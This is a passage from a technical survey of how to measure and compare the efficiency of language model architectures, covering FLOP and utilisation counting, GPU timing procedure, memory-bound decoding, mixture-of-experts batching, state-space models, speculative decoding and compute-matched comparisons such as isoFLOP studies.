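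The counter had a different error for hybrid models that combine attention, Mamba, ordinary feed-forward and mixture-of-experts layers. It treated every layer as attention plus an ordinary feed-forward block. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this gave an MFU of 24.51%, compared with a hardware measurement of 15.56%. After engineers gave each type of layer its own formula, the calculated MFU for a similar model was about 18%, within a percentage point of the hardware measurement.

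Excluding the 82 jobs with these errors raised the correlation between the two measures from 0.53 to 0.78. Both errors arose because the models differed from a standard transformer.

The hardware measure cannot replace a FLOP count, because it includes wasted arithmetic and leaves out work outside the tensor cores. In another job, MFU was 26% and the hardware measure was 34%. Pedersen and colleagues traced most of the gap to a repeated forward pass, and including that pass in the FLOP count raised the reported figure to 33%. They call this a corrected MFU, but by the usual definition it is the HFU, and the MFU is still 26%.

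### A timing procedure

Some causes of delay belong to the architecture and others to the test set-up. The following steps reduce the influence of the set-up when timing two models on the same hardware:

1. Tune each model separately. For throughput, try several batch sizes and use the fastest for each model. Hu's 16-bit run used a batch of two texts per chip, while his custom four-bit runs used four. For latency, give both models the same number of requests. If a model runs on several chips, tune how the program divides the work as well. When Ding and colleagues ran Megatron-LM with TorchTitan's best settings, a step took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.44.

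2. Check that the baseline runs as fast as it should. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) compares a new attention kernel with FlashAttention-4. In these tests, FlashAttention-4 peaked at 1,582.5 trillion FLOP/s, 1.9% below the 1,613 trillion in its own paper, so the baseline was working properly.

3. Fix the chip's clock speed if the hardware allows it, at a level that it can sustain without overheating. Otherwise, record the clock throughout the test. Use the same power limit for both models, since the same type of chip can run under different limits. The attention tests in step 2 include one set at 750 watts and another at 1,000.

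4. Run each model several times before starting the timer. The first runs may include compiling kernels and reserving memory. Fernandez and colleagues discarded ten passes, and Hu ignored the first 40 training steps.

5. Synchronise before starting and stopping the timer. The main processor usually launches a kernel and moves on without waiting for the GPU to finish. A simple timer may therefore measure only how long the launches took. PyTorch's `torch.cuda.synchronize()` makes the program wait until the GPU has finished its work.

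6. Repeat the measurement and report the median and the spread. Fernandez and colleagues averaged 100 passes, while Barba Roque and Cruz averaged 2,000 for each layer. Alternating between the models helps to prevent a gradual change in temperature or clock speed from favouring one of them.

7. Time the complete job as well as the individual kernels. Kernel times help to explain a result, but users wait for the whole job. FlashAttention made attention in GPT-2 up to 7.6 times as fast, but training the whole model became only about three times as fast.

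Kernel tests should also use the form of the operation that the model needs. In the forward pass, the new kernel in step 2 was about 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 when every token attended to every other, but 1.5% slower when tokens attended only to earlier ones, as they do in most language models.

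## Why generation time does not follow FLOPs

Decoding is usually memory-bound, so its speed depends mostly on how much data each step moves. A model with fewer FLOPs per token can be slower than one with more, and which is faster can change with batch size.

### The time to generate one token

Take a dense model with 8 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, on an H100. Generating one token for one request takes about 16 billion FLOPs, two for each parameter, and the chip has to read all 16 GB of weights to do it:

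arithmetic: 16 × 10^9 FLOPs ÷ (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) = 0.016 ms

reading the weights: 16 × 10^9 bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 4.8 ms

By the roofline model, the step takes at least 4.8 ms, which limits generation to about 209 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only 0.3% of that time. Storing the weights in 8 bits would halve the time spent reading them without changing the FLOP count.

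Prefill reads the weights once for the whole prompt. With 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 16 ms and reading the weights still takes 4.8 ms, so prefill is compute-bound and takes about 0.016 ms per token. Janapa Reddi's planning tool therefore estimates prefill time by dividing FLOPs by the achieved arithmetic rate, and decode time by dividing bytes of weights by memory bandwidth.

Real decode steps take longer than the limit. The two dense models that Marchenko and colleagues timed on an H100 took about 2.4 times as long per token as reading their weights would take at full bandwidth. The time still depends on bytes in a regular way. Beck and colleagues modelled the length of a decode step as the bytes moved divided by an effective bandwidth, plus a constant. After they fitted these two values to measurements, the formula closely matched the measured times of both transformers and xLSTM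 models. (For transformers, they improved the fit with another term that grows with the batch size.)

### What batching shares

A server can read each weight once and use it for every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives this formula for a dense model on one chip, when the texts are short:

time per step = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ peak FLOP/s)

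For the 8-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at a batch size of about 295. Below that size, adding a request takes almost no extra time, since a step takes 4.8 ms whether it produces one token or 200. Above it, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so each additional request slows down all the others and the average time per token produced stops falling.

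The KV cache spoils this result for longer texts, because the chip must also read every request's cache at each step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache of LLaMA-3 8B takes 537 MB for 4,096 tokens of text and 17.2 GB for 131,072, which is more than the weights. With 4,096 tokens per request, the limits on an H100 are:

| Requests in the batch | Weights read | Cache read | Shortest possible step | Tokens per second, all requests |
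|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 0.5 GB | 4.9 ms | 203 |
| 30 | 16 GB | 16.1 GB | 9.6 ms | 3,130 |
| 119 | 16 GB | 63.9 GB | 23.8 ms | 4,990 |

The chip's 80 GB of memory is full at 119 requests, so this model cannot reach a batch of 295 on one H100 at this length. If the chip did not have to read the cache, it would generate almost 25,000 tokens per second for 119 requests, five times as many as it does with those reads.

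A larger batch does not raise the number of FLOPs per byte read from the cache, because the data and the arithmetic grow in proportion. In LLaMA-3 8B, four query heads share each key and value. Each of these heads does two FLOPs with each number read from the cache, and each number takes two bytes, so attention performs about 4 FLOPs per byte at any batch size and stays memory-bound.

Some designs avoid this limit. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for each head. According to Erdil, this shrinks the cache but quadruples the arithmetic in attention, so long-text inference with such models tends to be compute-bound.

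### A dense model against a mixture-of-experts model

Suppose a company is choosing between this 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The mixture-of-experts model needs 6 billion FLOPs per token and the 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion, so the mixture-of-experts model is always more efficient when measured by FLOPs.

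By time, the answer depends on the batch, because different requests use different experts and the chip has to read every expert that any of them needs. If each token uses k of E experts, and the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, Erdil's formula for a batch of b requests is:

parameters read = shared parameters + (1 − (1 − k/E)^b) × parameters in experts

The table assumes 8 of 128 experts per token, 1.2 billion shared parameters and 28.8 billion in the experts. It ignores the KV cache.

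| Batch size | Parameters read, mixture of experts | Step time, mixture of experts | Step time, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 billion | 1.8 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 4 | 7.8 billion | 4.6 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 16 | 19.7 billion | 11.8 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 30.0 billion | 17.9 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 1,024 | 30.0 billion | 17.9 ms | 16.6 ms |
| 2,048 | 30.0 billion | 17.9 ms | 33.1 ms |

For a single request, the mixture-of-experts model is 2.7 times as fast as the dense model, exactly as its lower FLOP count predicts. It becomes slower at a batch size of five. At 256, it reads nearly every expert and takes almost four times as long as the dense model, despite doing 62% less arithmetic. It becomes faster again only above about 1,100 requests, where the dense model is limited by compute and the mixture-of-experts model is still limited by the time needed to read its weights.

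These times assume that the chip runs at its peak rates, that routing takes no time, and that the chip can read weights for one layer while computing another. Without that overlap, the last crossover moves to about 1,250 requests, because the shared layers become compute-bound at far fewer requests than the experts do.

Memory makes the last crossover hard to reach. The mixture-of-experts model's weights occupy 60 GB, leaving 20 GB of an H100 for the cache. If the model has the shape of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token takes about 98 kilobytes of cache, so 1,100 requests could average only 185 tokens each. At 4,096 tokens each, only 49 requests fit. A step at that batch size takes at least 23 ms, including the time to read the cache, compared with 13 ms for the dense model.

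Eight H100s have enough memory for 1,100 such requests, but with that many, the cache matters more than the weights. Ignoring traffic between the chips, the mixture-of-experts model becomes faster at about 330 requests instead of 1,100, because its cache is a quarter smaller than the dense model's. The smaller cache is unrelated to the model's experts or FLOP count.

### Timings of mixture-of-experts models

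In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100. A mixture-of-experts layer's running time rose roughly in line with the number of different experts in use. At a batch size of 16, the formula predicts 82 experts per layer, ten times as many as for a single request.

They then changed the routing. Each token kept its few most important experts and chose the rest from those the chip had to load anyway for other tokens. At a batch size of 16, this made the layers 39% faster without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Tokens could still use up to eight experts each, so most of the saving came from reading fewer weights. In the much larger Qwen3-235B, the saving was 15%.

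Based on the H100's peak figures, a dense model becomes compute-bound at a batch size of 295. The same calculation gives about 4,700 for the experts, because each expert receives on average only one sixteenth of the tokens. Oncescu and colleagues estimate a lower threshold for the experts, about 1,600, which is still far above that of a dense model.

The share of experts that a batch of a given size uses depends on the model and on how evenly its router distributes tokens among them. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. With 8 of 128 experts per token and perfectly even routing, the formula gives 87% and 98%.

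When one person runs a model locally, the batch size is usually 1, which suits a mixture of experts. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a dense Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters took a median of 79.0 seconds per task. A mixture-of-experts version with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, took 23.3 seconds. It was only 3.4 times as fast, although it uses a ninth as many parameters per token. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the architecture, and the two models may have written answers of different lengths.

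### Mamba-3 and the use of idle arithmetic

If decode leaves the arithmetic units idle, a designer can add FLOPs without slowing the model down much. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a state-space model. The model's "multi-input, multi-output" form does up to four times as many FLOPs per decode step as Mamba-2 with the same state size, and each step takes a similar time.

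For each token, a Mamba-2 head uses one value, one key and one query. The multi-input form uses several of each (four in the experiments) but keeps the state the same size. Since the state makes up nearly all the data the chip has to move, the total hardly increases. The chip's tensor cores also do the extra work quickly, because it consists of matrix products.

For one head with a 128 × 64 state in 16-bit numbers, the paper's formulas give the following. (They leave out an extra term in Mamba-3's update rule.)

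| | Single-input | Multi-input, four of each |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token | 40,896 | 139,008 |
| Bytes read | 17,026 | 18,946 |
| FLOPs per byte read | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| FLOPs per byte, counting the write of the new state | 1.2 | 3.9 |

The change increases the FLOPs 3.4-fold and the bytes by 11%. The layer is still memory-bound on an H100, so in principle it could do more arithmetic without taking longer.

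Lahoti and colleagues timed the decode kernels on an H100 with a batch of 128, and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens to compare their quality:

| | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3, single-input | Mamba-3, multi-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode kernel, 16-bit, state size 128 | 0.203 ms | 0.156 ms | 0.179 ms |
| Average benchmark score | 55.7 | 56.4 | 57.6 |

It is fairer to compare the two Mamba-3 versions with each other than with Mamba-2. Both differ from Mamba-2 in several other ways, and their decode kernels use a different programming language from the Mamba-2 kernel, so part of their speed advantage may come from software. The multi-input version took 15% longer than the other Mamba-3 version and scored 1.2 points higher. Lahoti and colleagues made its feed-forward blocks 6.6% narrower to keep the parameter count equal. The gain in score was similar at 440 million parameters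 but only 0.1 points at 180 million.

The additional FLOPs do add time when the chip is compute-bound. Prefill of 16,384 tokens took 20% longer with the multi-input form, and its training kernels were about half as fast. A FLOP count would overstate how much this design slows text generation, but it is useful for anticipating slower training.

Comparisons with transformers depend heavily on sequence length. Llama-3.2-1B took about 6% less time than the multi-input model to prefill and decode 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, it took 6.4 times as long as the multi-input model, because its cache had grown while the multi-input model's state had stayed the same size.

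### Two counts of the same memory traffic

In the Mamba-3 paper, Lahoti and colleagues put the arithmetic intensity of ordinary Mamba decoding at about 2.5 FLOPs per byte. In *ReplaySSM*, Liou and colleagues give 1.25 for a 16-bit state. Both papers count about five FLOPs for every number in the state, but they count bytes differently. The Mamba-3 paper counts only the bytes of the inputs, which include the old state but not the new one. *ReplaySSM* counts both reading the old state and writing the new one, which doubles the bytes.

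The lower figure describes ordinary decoding better, because the chip has to store the new state for the next step. In practice the intensity is often even lower. All four hybrid models that Liou and colleagues tested keep their state in 32-bit numbers by default, which gives 0.63 FLOPs per byte. As with the KV cache, batching does not raise the intensity, because every request has its own state.

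Memory traffic explains why state updates take so much time in Nemotron-3-Super despite their tiny share of its FLOPs. Each of the 40 Mamba-2 layers holds 4 MiB of state per request, which the chip reads and writes at every step. With 256 requests, the chip moves 86 GB of state per step, more than the 120-billion-parameter model's weights occupy at four bits. On one B300 chip, the state updates took more time than any other part of the model until the text reached about 100,000 tokens.

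ReplaySSM reduces the writing by storing a new state only once every 16 tokens. It calculates each output from an older copy of the state and a short list of recent inputs. This cuts the traffic by 42% for Nemotron-3-Super. The method described for ordinary decoding rebuilds the current state at every step, which by the paper's formulas takes about four times as much arithmetic on average. At a batch size of 256, ReplaySSM still made whole decode steps 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast in the four models.

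ReplaySSM made decode steps 1% to 4% slower with a single request. In that case, the ordinary kernel used only 9% to 22% of the memory bandwidth, so its speed depended on fixed delays rather than on how many bytes it moved. Counting memory traffic can therefore be as misleading as counting FLOPs when there is too little work to keep the chip busy.

### Kinetics and the cost of long answers

Many models now answer hard questions by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, or by making several attempts. A developer can spend a fixed budget on a small model that writes a lot or on a large one that writes less. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that earlier studies misjudged this choice because they measured the budget in FLOPs. They propose "equivalent FLOPs" instead:

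eFLOPs = FLOPs + bytes read from memory × hardware ratio

The hardware ratio is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth, so the second term converts reading time into the arithmetic that the chip could have done meanwhile. For one attempt with a short prompt and an answer of L tokens, this becomes:

eFLOPs ≈ 2 × P × L + r × D × L² + ratio × D × L²

P is the number of active parameters, D is how many numbers the cache holds per token, and r is the number of query heads that share each key and value. The three terms are for arithmetic with the weights, arithmetic in attention, and reading the cache. The formula leaves out reading the weights, assuming that each read is shared across a large batch.

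The last term adds proportionally more for small models, because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights and needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache. For an answer of 8,192 tokens, the larger model needs about 34 times as many FLOPs as the smaller one, but only 2.8 times as many eFLOPs with the H100's ratio of 295.

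Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, limiting either the length of the answer or the number of attempts. They then identified the most accurate model at each budget. When the budget was measured in FLOPs, every size was the best choice over some range. When it was measured in eFLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even where accuracy was below 40%, and the smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Using the specifications of NVIDIA's B200, choosing the model by eFLOPs reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

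They conclude that developers should spend a larger budget first on a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then on longer answers or more attempts. This threshold is approximate because the next smaller model they tested had 8 billion parameters. In another family, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion, so it seems to depend on how well each model in a family performs as well as on the hardware.

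The accuracy figures come from real model outputs, but the resource estimates come from the formula, so the experiments do not measure how long a server would take. The tests with several attempts also used an oracle, which counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. A real system has to pick out the correct answer, which is often difficult without a reliable way to check it.

The assumption of a large batch matters most. When a home computer handles one request at a time, the chip reads all the weights for every token. Including these reads in the example above makes the total for Qwen3-32B about 39 times that for Qwen3-0.6B, close to the ratio by FLOPs. Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that small models may be more appropriate for local use.

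In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) later measured whole systems, timing models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on up to four GH200 chips, with answers of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose with the time spent on an answer and then levelled off. Using four chips made a 14-billion-parameter model only 1.7 times as fast on average and made the 1.5-billion-parameter models slower. They attribute this to the chips waiting for one another. These results support measuring time directly, but they don't test the 14-billion threshold, which still rests on the cost formula.

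### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses extra FLOPs to reduce latency. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The main model keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model processes the latest token and four draft tokens together, and accepts two of the drafts. The pass takes 80 billion FLOPs and produces three tokens, so the FLOPs per token rise from 16 to 27 billion. But the chip reads the weights only once, so the time per token falls from 4.8 to 1.6 ms, plus the drafter's time. Zhao and colleagues found that even a very simple drafter, which looks for repeated phrases in the text, consistently reduced latency.

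A mixture-of-experts model should gain less from speculative decoding, because the drafts use additional experts. In the idealised 30-billion-parameter model, processing five tokens means reading three times as many weights as processing one, which would cancel out the gain from producing three tokens. In practice the penalty is smaller. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) measures the ratio of an ordinary step's time to a checking step's time. Estimates based on bytes of weights were too low for every model tested, by 0.06 for Mixtral (large experts) and by 0.37 for Qwen3-235B (small experts). Other work evidently takes up part of each step, so the idealised times above probably exaggerate how quickly a mixture-of-experts model slows down as a small batch grows.

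Speculative decoding also helps less on a busy server, where many requests already share the weights. With hybrid models, the server must be able to undo the effect of rejected drafts on the state. The serving program vLLM does this by saving a copy of the state after each draft. Liou and colleagues found that, for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with up to 512 requests at a time, writing these copies made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. ReplaySSM only has to discard the rejected inputs from its list, and in the same test it produced 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary decoding.

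## Choosing what to hold equal when comparing architectures

Two architectures rarely have the same parameter count, FLOPs and running time all at once, so anyone comparing their quality has to choose which to hold equal. That choice often decides which model wins. Quality here usually means validation loss, the model's average error in predicting text outside its training data.

| What is equal | How to set it up | Question it answers | Designs it tends to favour |
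|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Adjust width or depth until the counts agree | Which design does best in a given amount of memory? | Those that do more arithmetic with each parameter, such as looped models |
| Training tokens | Train both models on the same text | Which design learns most from a fixed supply of text? | Those that do more arithmetic per token |
| FLOPs | Count the operations of both, then adjust size or training length | Which design makes the best use of a given amount of arithmetic? | Those whose parameters do little arithmetic, such as mixture-of-experts models, and those whose operations run slowly |
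| Running time | Give both the same time on the same hardware | Which design does best on this machine with this software? | Those made of large matrix products with well-developed kernels |

Researchers often compare architectures by training models with the same number of parameters on the same tokens. This doesn't limit how much arithmetic each model does, so a design that does more has an advantage.

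FLOP-matching is harder to set up because there are several ways to do it. If a new design does twice as much arithmetic per token as the baseline, a researcher can shrink the new model, enlarge the baseline or train the baseline on twice as much text. The choice can change which architecture performs better.

### *The Efficiency Misnomer*

In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, the standard reference on this problem, Dehghani and colleagues argue that any single measure of efficiency can mislead. Their main example compares standard transformers with Universal Transformers, which apply one layer repeatedly, and Switch Transformers, which are mixture-of-experts models. They plotted quality against parameter count, FLOPs and throughput, using 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips.

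The Universal Transformer looked efficient only by parameter count. The Switch Transformer was very efficient by FLOPs or throughput, but it always performed worse than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. A team that compared designs only by parameter count could easily have chosen the wrong one to scale up.

Their clearest numbers come from ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images. It cuts each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so larger patches mean fewer tokens:

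| Model | Patch width in pixels | Tokens per image | Million parameters | Billion FLOPs | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/64 | 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

ViT-B/64 has 10% more parameters than ViT-B/8 because it needs a larger matrix to turn each patch into a vector, but it does 84 times less arithmetic. Matching these models by parameter count would therefore do almost nothing to equalize the computation needed to run them.

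Matching parameter counts is also unfair to encoder–decoder models, which process the input with one stack of layers and generate the output with another. A model with 12 layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a 24-layer decoder-only model, the usual design for language models. But each token passes through only one of the two stacks, so the encoder–decoder model does about half the arithmetic and runs about twice as fast.

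ByT5, another of their examples, reads single bytes and therefore needs almost no embedding table. Its developers enlarged its layers until it had as many parameters as a model with an ordinary vocabulary. The added parameters require much more arithmetic than the embedding parameters they replaced, so the "small" and "base" versions of ByT5 are much slower than other models with those labels.

FLOP-matching can be just as unfair. The Perceiver IO paper compared its model, which saves arithmetic by shortening the input, with a version of BERT shrunk to use the same amount of compute. According to Dehghani and colleagues, the shrunken BERT had 20 million parameters and six layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. BERT had too little capacity to do well. Matching the two by speed would have allowed a larger BERT, since a chip can run six layers in much less time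 than 40.

Much of the measured evidence in *The Efficiency Misnomer* comes from image models, and its points about ByT5 and BERT are criticisms of other people's comparisons rather than new experiments. The paper also dates from 2021, before most current language models. However, the factors it uses to explain its findings, namely repeated layers, sparse layers and the number of tokens, affect the efficiency of language models in the same way. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available efficiency measure and limiting each claim to the set-up tested.

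### State-Prediction Separation

A recent design shows how much a comparison depends on how researchers equalise compute. An ordinary transformer uses each token's vector both to predict the next token and to supply keys and values for later tokens. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, proposed separating these two functions. Their model, SPS, inserts a learned placeholder after every token and predicts the next token from it. Later tokens can read the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but only those of recent placeholders.

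SPS uses the same weights for tokens and placeholders, so it has as many parameters as an ordinary transformer. But it processes twice as many positions, and it needed 1.72 to 1.97 times as many training FLOPs at the five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters. After 20 billion tokens, its validation loss was lower at every size, by 0.042 for the smallest model and 0.068 for the largest.

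Part of this gain comes from the extra arithmetic. Monea and colleagues also trained a control model with the same placeholders, parameters and FLOPs, in which one position still does both jobs. It achieved half of SPS's improvement at the smallest size and about 70% at the largest. Separating the jobs therefore seems to account for about 0.02 of the gain at every size.

When Monea and colleagues equalised FLOPs by training an ordinary transformer of the same size for longer, SPS eventually won at every size. Even twice as many tokens were not enough for the ordinary model to catch up. They then let each design use whichever of the five sizes gave the lowest loss for a given budget:

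| Training FLOPs | Ordinary transformer: loss (parameters, tokens) | SPS: loss (parameters, tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^19 | 2.934 (379 million, 4.6 billion) | 2.979 (379 million, 2.4 billion) |
| 4.1 × 10^19 | 2.806 (831 million, 5.6 billion) | 2.825 (379 million, 6.1 billion) |
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.674 (1.68 billion, 8.7 billion) | 2.677 (831 million, 8.5 billion) |
| 2.6 × 10^20 | 2.598 (1.68 billion, 18.4 billion) | 2.593 (1.68 billion, 9.3 billion) |

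The ordinary transformer was better up to about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, after which SPS took a small lead. That lead may be partly due to the limited range of model sizes. The ordinary transformer had already reached the largest available size at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, so it could use a bigger budget only by training on more text. A larger ordinary transformer might have stayed ahead.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, tested SPS again and added a design called Sequential. Its first six layers build a record of the text. The other six make the prediction. They start from a fresh embedding of the current token, and each reads the output of the sixth layer. This separates building the record from making the prediction without processing any position twice.

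| Model | Million parameters outside embeddings | Billion FLOPs per token, forward pass | Billion training tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 92 | 0.414 | 20 | 2.865 |
| SPS | 92 | 0.756 | 20 | 2.797 |
| Transformer, 24 layers | 184 | 0.751 | 20 | 2.756 |
| Sequential | 92 | 0.414 | 20 | 2.801 |
| Sequential, trained for longer | 92 | 0.414 | 36.5 | 2.760 |

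SPS beats the 12-layer transformer, which has the same number of parameters, but loses to the 24-layer transformer, which uses as many FLOPs. Sequential performs nearly as well as SPS with 55% of the FLOPs per token, and better when both are trained with the same total FLOPs. At 327 million parameters, SPS was ahead by 0.028 when both models were trained on the same number of tokens, but behind by 0.025 when both used the same training FLOPs.

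The 24-layer transformer and the longer Sequential run are single runs, but their leads over SPS are several times the usual difference between Kim's repeated runs. The match between Sequential and the 12-layer transformer leaves out a second input table, which adds 39 million parameters. When Kim replaced this table with a single learned vector to check whether it explained the gain, the loss rose only to 2.805.

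Monea and colleagues consider the token-matched comparison the most relevant in practice. Developers commonly train every size of a model family on the same large amount of text, and good text may run out. But a developer with limited text can also use extra FLOPs on a larger transformer, and in Kim's experiment this worked better than SPS on the same 20 billion tokens.

The case for SPS is stronger when memory or generation speed is the constraint. In a test with 16 requests at a time, SPS produced only 5% to 10% fewer tokens per second than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Decoding is usually memory-bound, so processing the placeholder along with the token adds little time. A transformer with twice as many layers would have to read about twice as many weights at every step.

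### Letting each design find its best size

An isoFLOP comparison lets each architecture use the model size that suits it best at a given training budget. Researchers fix a budget in FLOPs, train models of many sizes, and give each the number of tokens that uses up the budget. A curve through the resulting losses shows the best size for that budget. Researchers repeat this for several budgets and for each architecture, then compare the lowest points of the curves.

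Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM with transformers of the Llama 2 type partly in this way. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Some runs followed the isoFLOP design, and others used fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. At equal FLOPs, xLSTM had the lower loss across the range, including for small models trained on far more text than is optimal for training compute, which developers often prefer because they take little compute to run.

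The isoFLOP runs suggest a reason. At each compute budget, the best xLSTM had more parameters than the best transformer but was trained on a similar number of tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of these best models against their parameter counts, both architectures fell close to the same line. So xLSTM doesn't seem to get more out of each parameter. Its layers use fewer FLOPs to combine information from different tokens, which leaves more for additional parameters.

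The size of the advantage therefore depends on text length. Beck and colleagues repeated the isoFLOP runs with texts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. As the texts became longer, attention took more of the transformer's budget, and the best transformer size fell sharply, while the best xLSTM size fell only slightly. The gap at one length is a poor guide to the gap at another, so the length used in a comparison should match the intended use. Losses at different lengths are also not comparable, because longer sequences can hold longer documents, which changes the mix of text.

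Both architectures used a training recipe that the xLSTM team had developed for its own 7-billion-parameter model, which might favour xLSTM. Some of the researchers behind the comparison work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. However, the best transformer size grew with compute at the rate that Porian and colleagues had found, which suggests that the baseline was reasonably well trained. A bigger limitation is that every layer of the baseline transformers uses full attention, whereas many current models use sliding windows in most layers and so avoid much of the arithmetic that xLSTM saves.

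For inference, Beck and colleagues compared models of equal size on one GPU, with one request at a time. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM took 30% to 50% less time to produce the first token. After that, the largest xLSTM took less time per token than the smallest transformer. Equal size is a sensible choice here because the best models of either type have similar losses at equal size. However, because the tests used one request at a time, the results are little help in predicting performance on a busy server.

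### Models with different tokenizers

All the comparisons so far use the same tokenizer for both models. If the tokenizers differ, loss per token is as misleading as FLOPs per token, because a longer token is harder to predict but covers more text. Matching the number of training tokens doesn't help, since 20 billion tokens from one tokenizer may contain much more text than 20 billion from another.

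Bytes are a better unit, since the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Training programs normally report loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. The conversions are:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token × number of tokens) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

FLOPs per byte = FLOPs per token × number of tokens ÷ number of bytes

Suppose that one tokenizer splits a million bytes of text into 250,000 tokens and another splits it into 200,000. A model using the first tokenizer has a loss of 2.80 nats per token, and a model using the second has a loss of 3.30. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its loss is 0.95 bits per byte and the first model's is 1.01. If both models use a billion FLOPs per token, the second also uses fewer FLOPs per byte, 200 million instead of 250 million.

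Both models have to process the same text. Bits per byte is not comparable across texts in different languages, because most letters in English take one byte, while characters in many other scripts take two or three.

The same units show what happened to ByT5. Kim's 12-layer transformer can serve as an illustration. It has 92.0 million parameters in its layers and 38.6 million in each of two vocabulary tables, of which only the output table does much arithmetic. Suppose a token averages four bytes. The table compares this model with two byte-level versions, leaving out attention scores:

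| Model | Total parameters | Million FLOPs per token | Million FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vocabulary | 169 million | 261 | 65 |
| Bytes, same layers | 92 million | 184 | 184 |
| Bytes, layers enlarged to match parameters | 169 million | 338 | 338 |

For a given text, a byte-level model takes 2.8 times as much arithmetic as a token-level model with the same layers, and 5.2 times as much when the two models have the same number of parameters. Attention widens the gap because the byte-level model has four times as many positions, and each attends to four times as many earlier positions.

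Newer byte-level models, such as Bolmo (2025), avoid most of this by grouping bytes and running their largest layers once per group. Their FLOPs per byte depend on the average group length, so a comparison needs to include that length.

### Equal parameters and FLOPs, unequal times

Models with the same parameter count and FLOPs can still differ in running time. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) provides an extreme example. Between its matrix products, a normal feed-forward block applies the same fixed function to every number, whereas a Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns these functions during training. One version in the paper builds them from Chebyshev polynomials.

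This version and an ordinary model both had 11.6 million parameters, and the FLOPs needed by their feed-forward blocks differed by only about 0.7%. On an Apple M4 Pro chip, a forward pass took 130.3 milliseconds, compared with 25.6 for the ordinary model. Alves and Vicente report utilisation of 14.1% for this version and 71.8% for the ordinary model, but both percentages look too high. A model of this size needs about 24 million FLOPs per token, so the measured speeds would correspond to about 2% and 10% of the peak rate they assume. The ratio of about five between the two utilisation figures is still correct, because it follows from the running times.

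Nearly all the extra time went into the polynomials. In one feed-forward block, the matrix products took 2.0 milliseconds and the polynomials 18.4. Each model trained for 8,000 steps on a small set of conversations and reached a loss of 0.277, so the models would tie in a comparison by parameters, tokens or FLOPs. But training took 1,246 seconds with the polynomials and 562 without, so in the same time the ordinary model could have trained for more than twice as many steps.

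Memory traffic can have a similar but smaller effect. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) modifies Gated DeltaNet, which updates its whole fixed-size state for every token. The modified version, SDM, has a state thousands of times larger but reads and writes only a few dozen slots per token in each head, so its FLOPs hardly change. With 8 billion parameters, SDM reached a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet, but each training step took 2.52 seconds instead of 2.18. The larger state doesn't fit in the chip's fast memory, so the chip has to fetch the slots from main memory.

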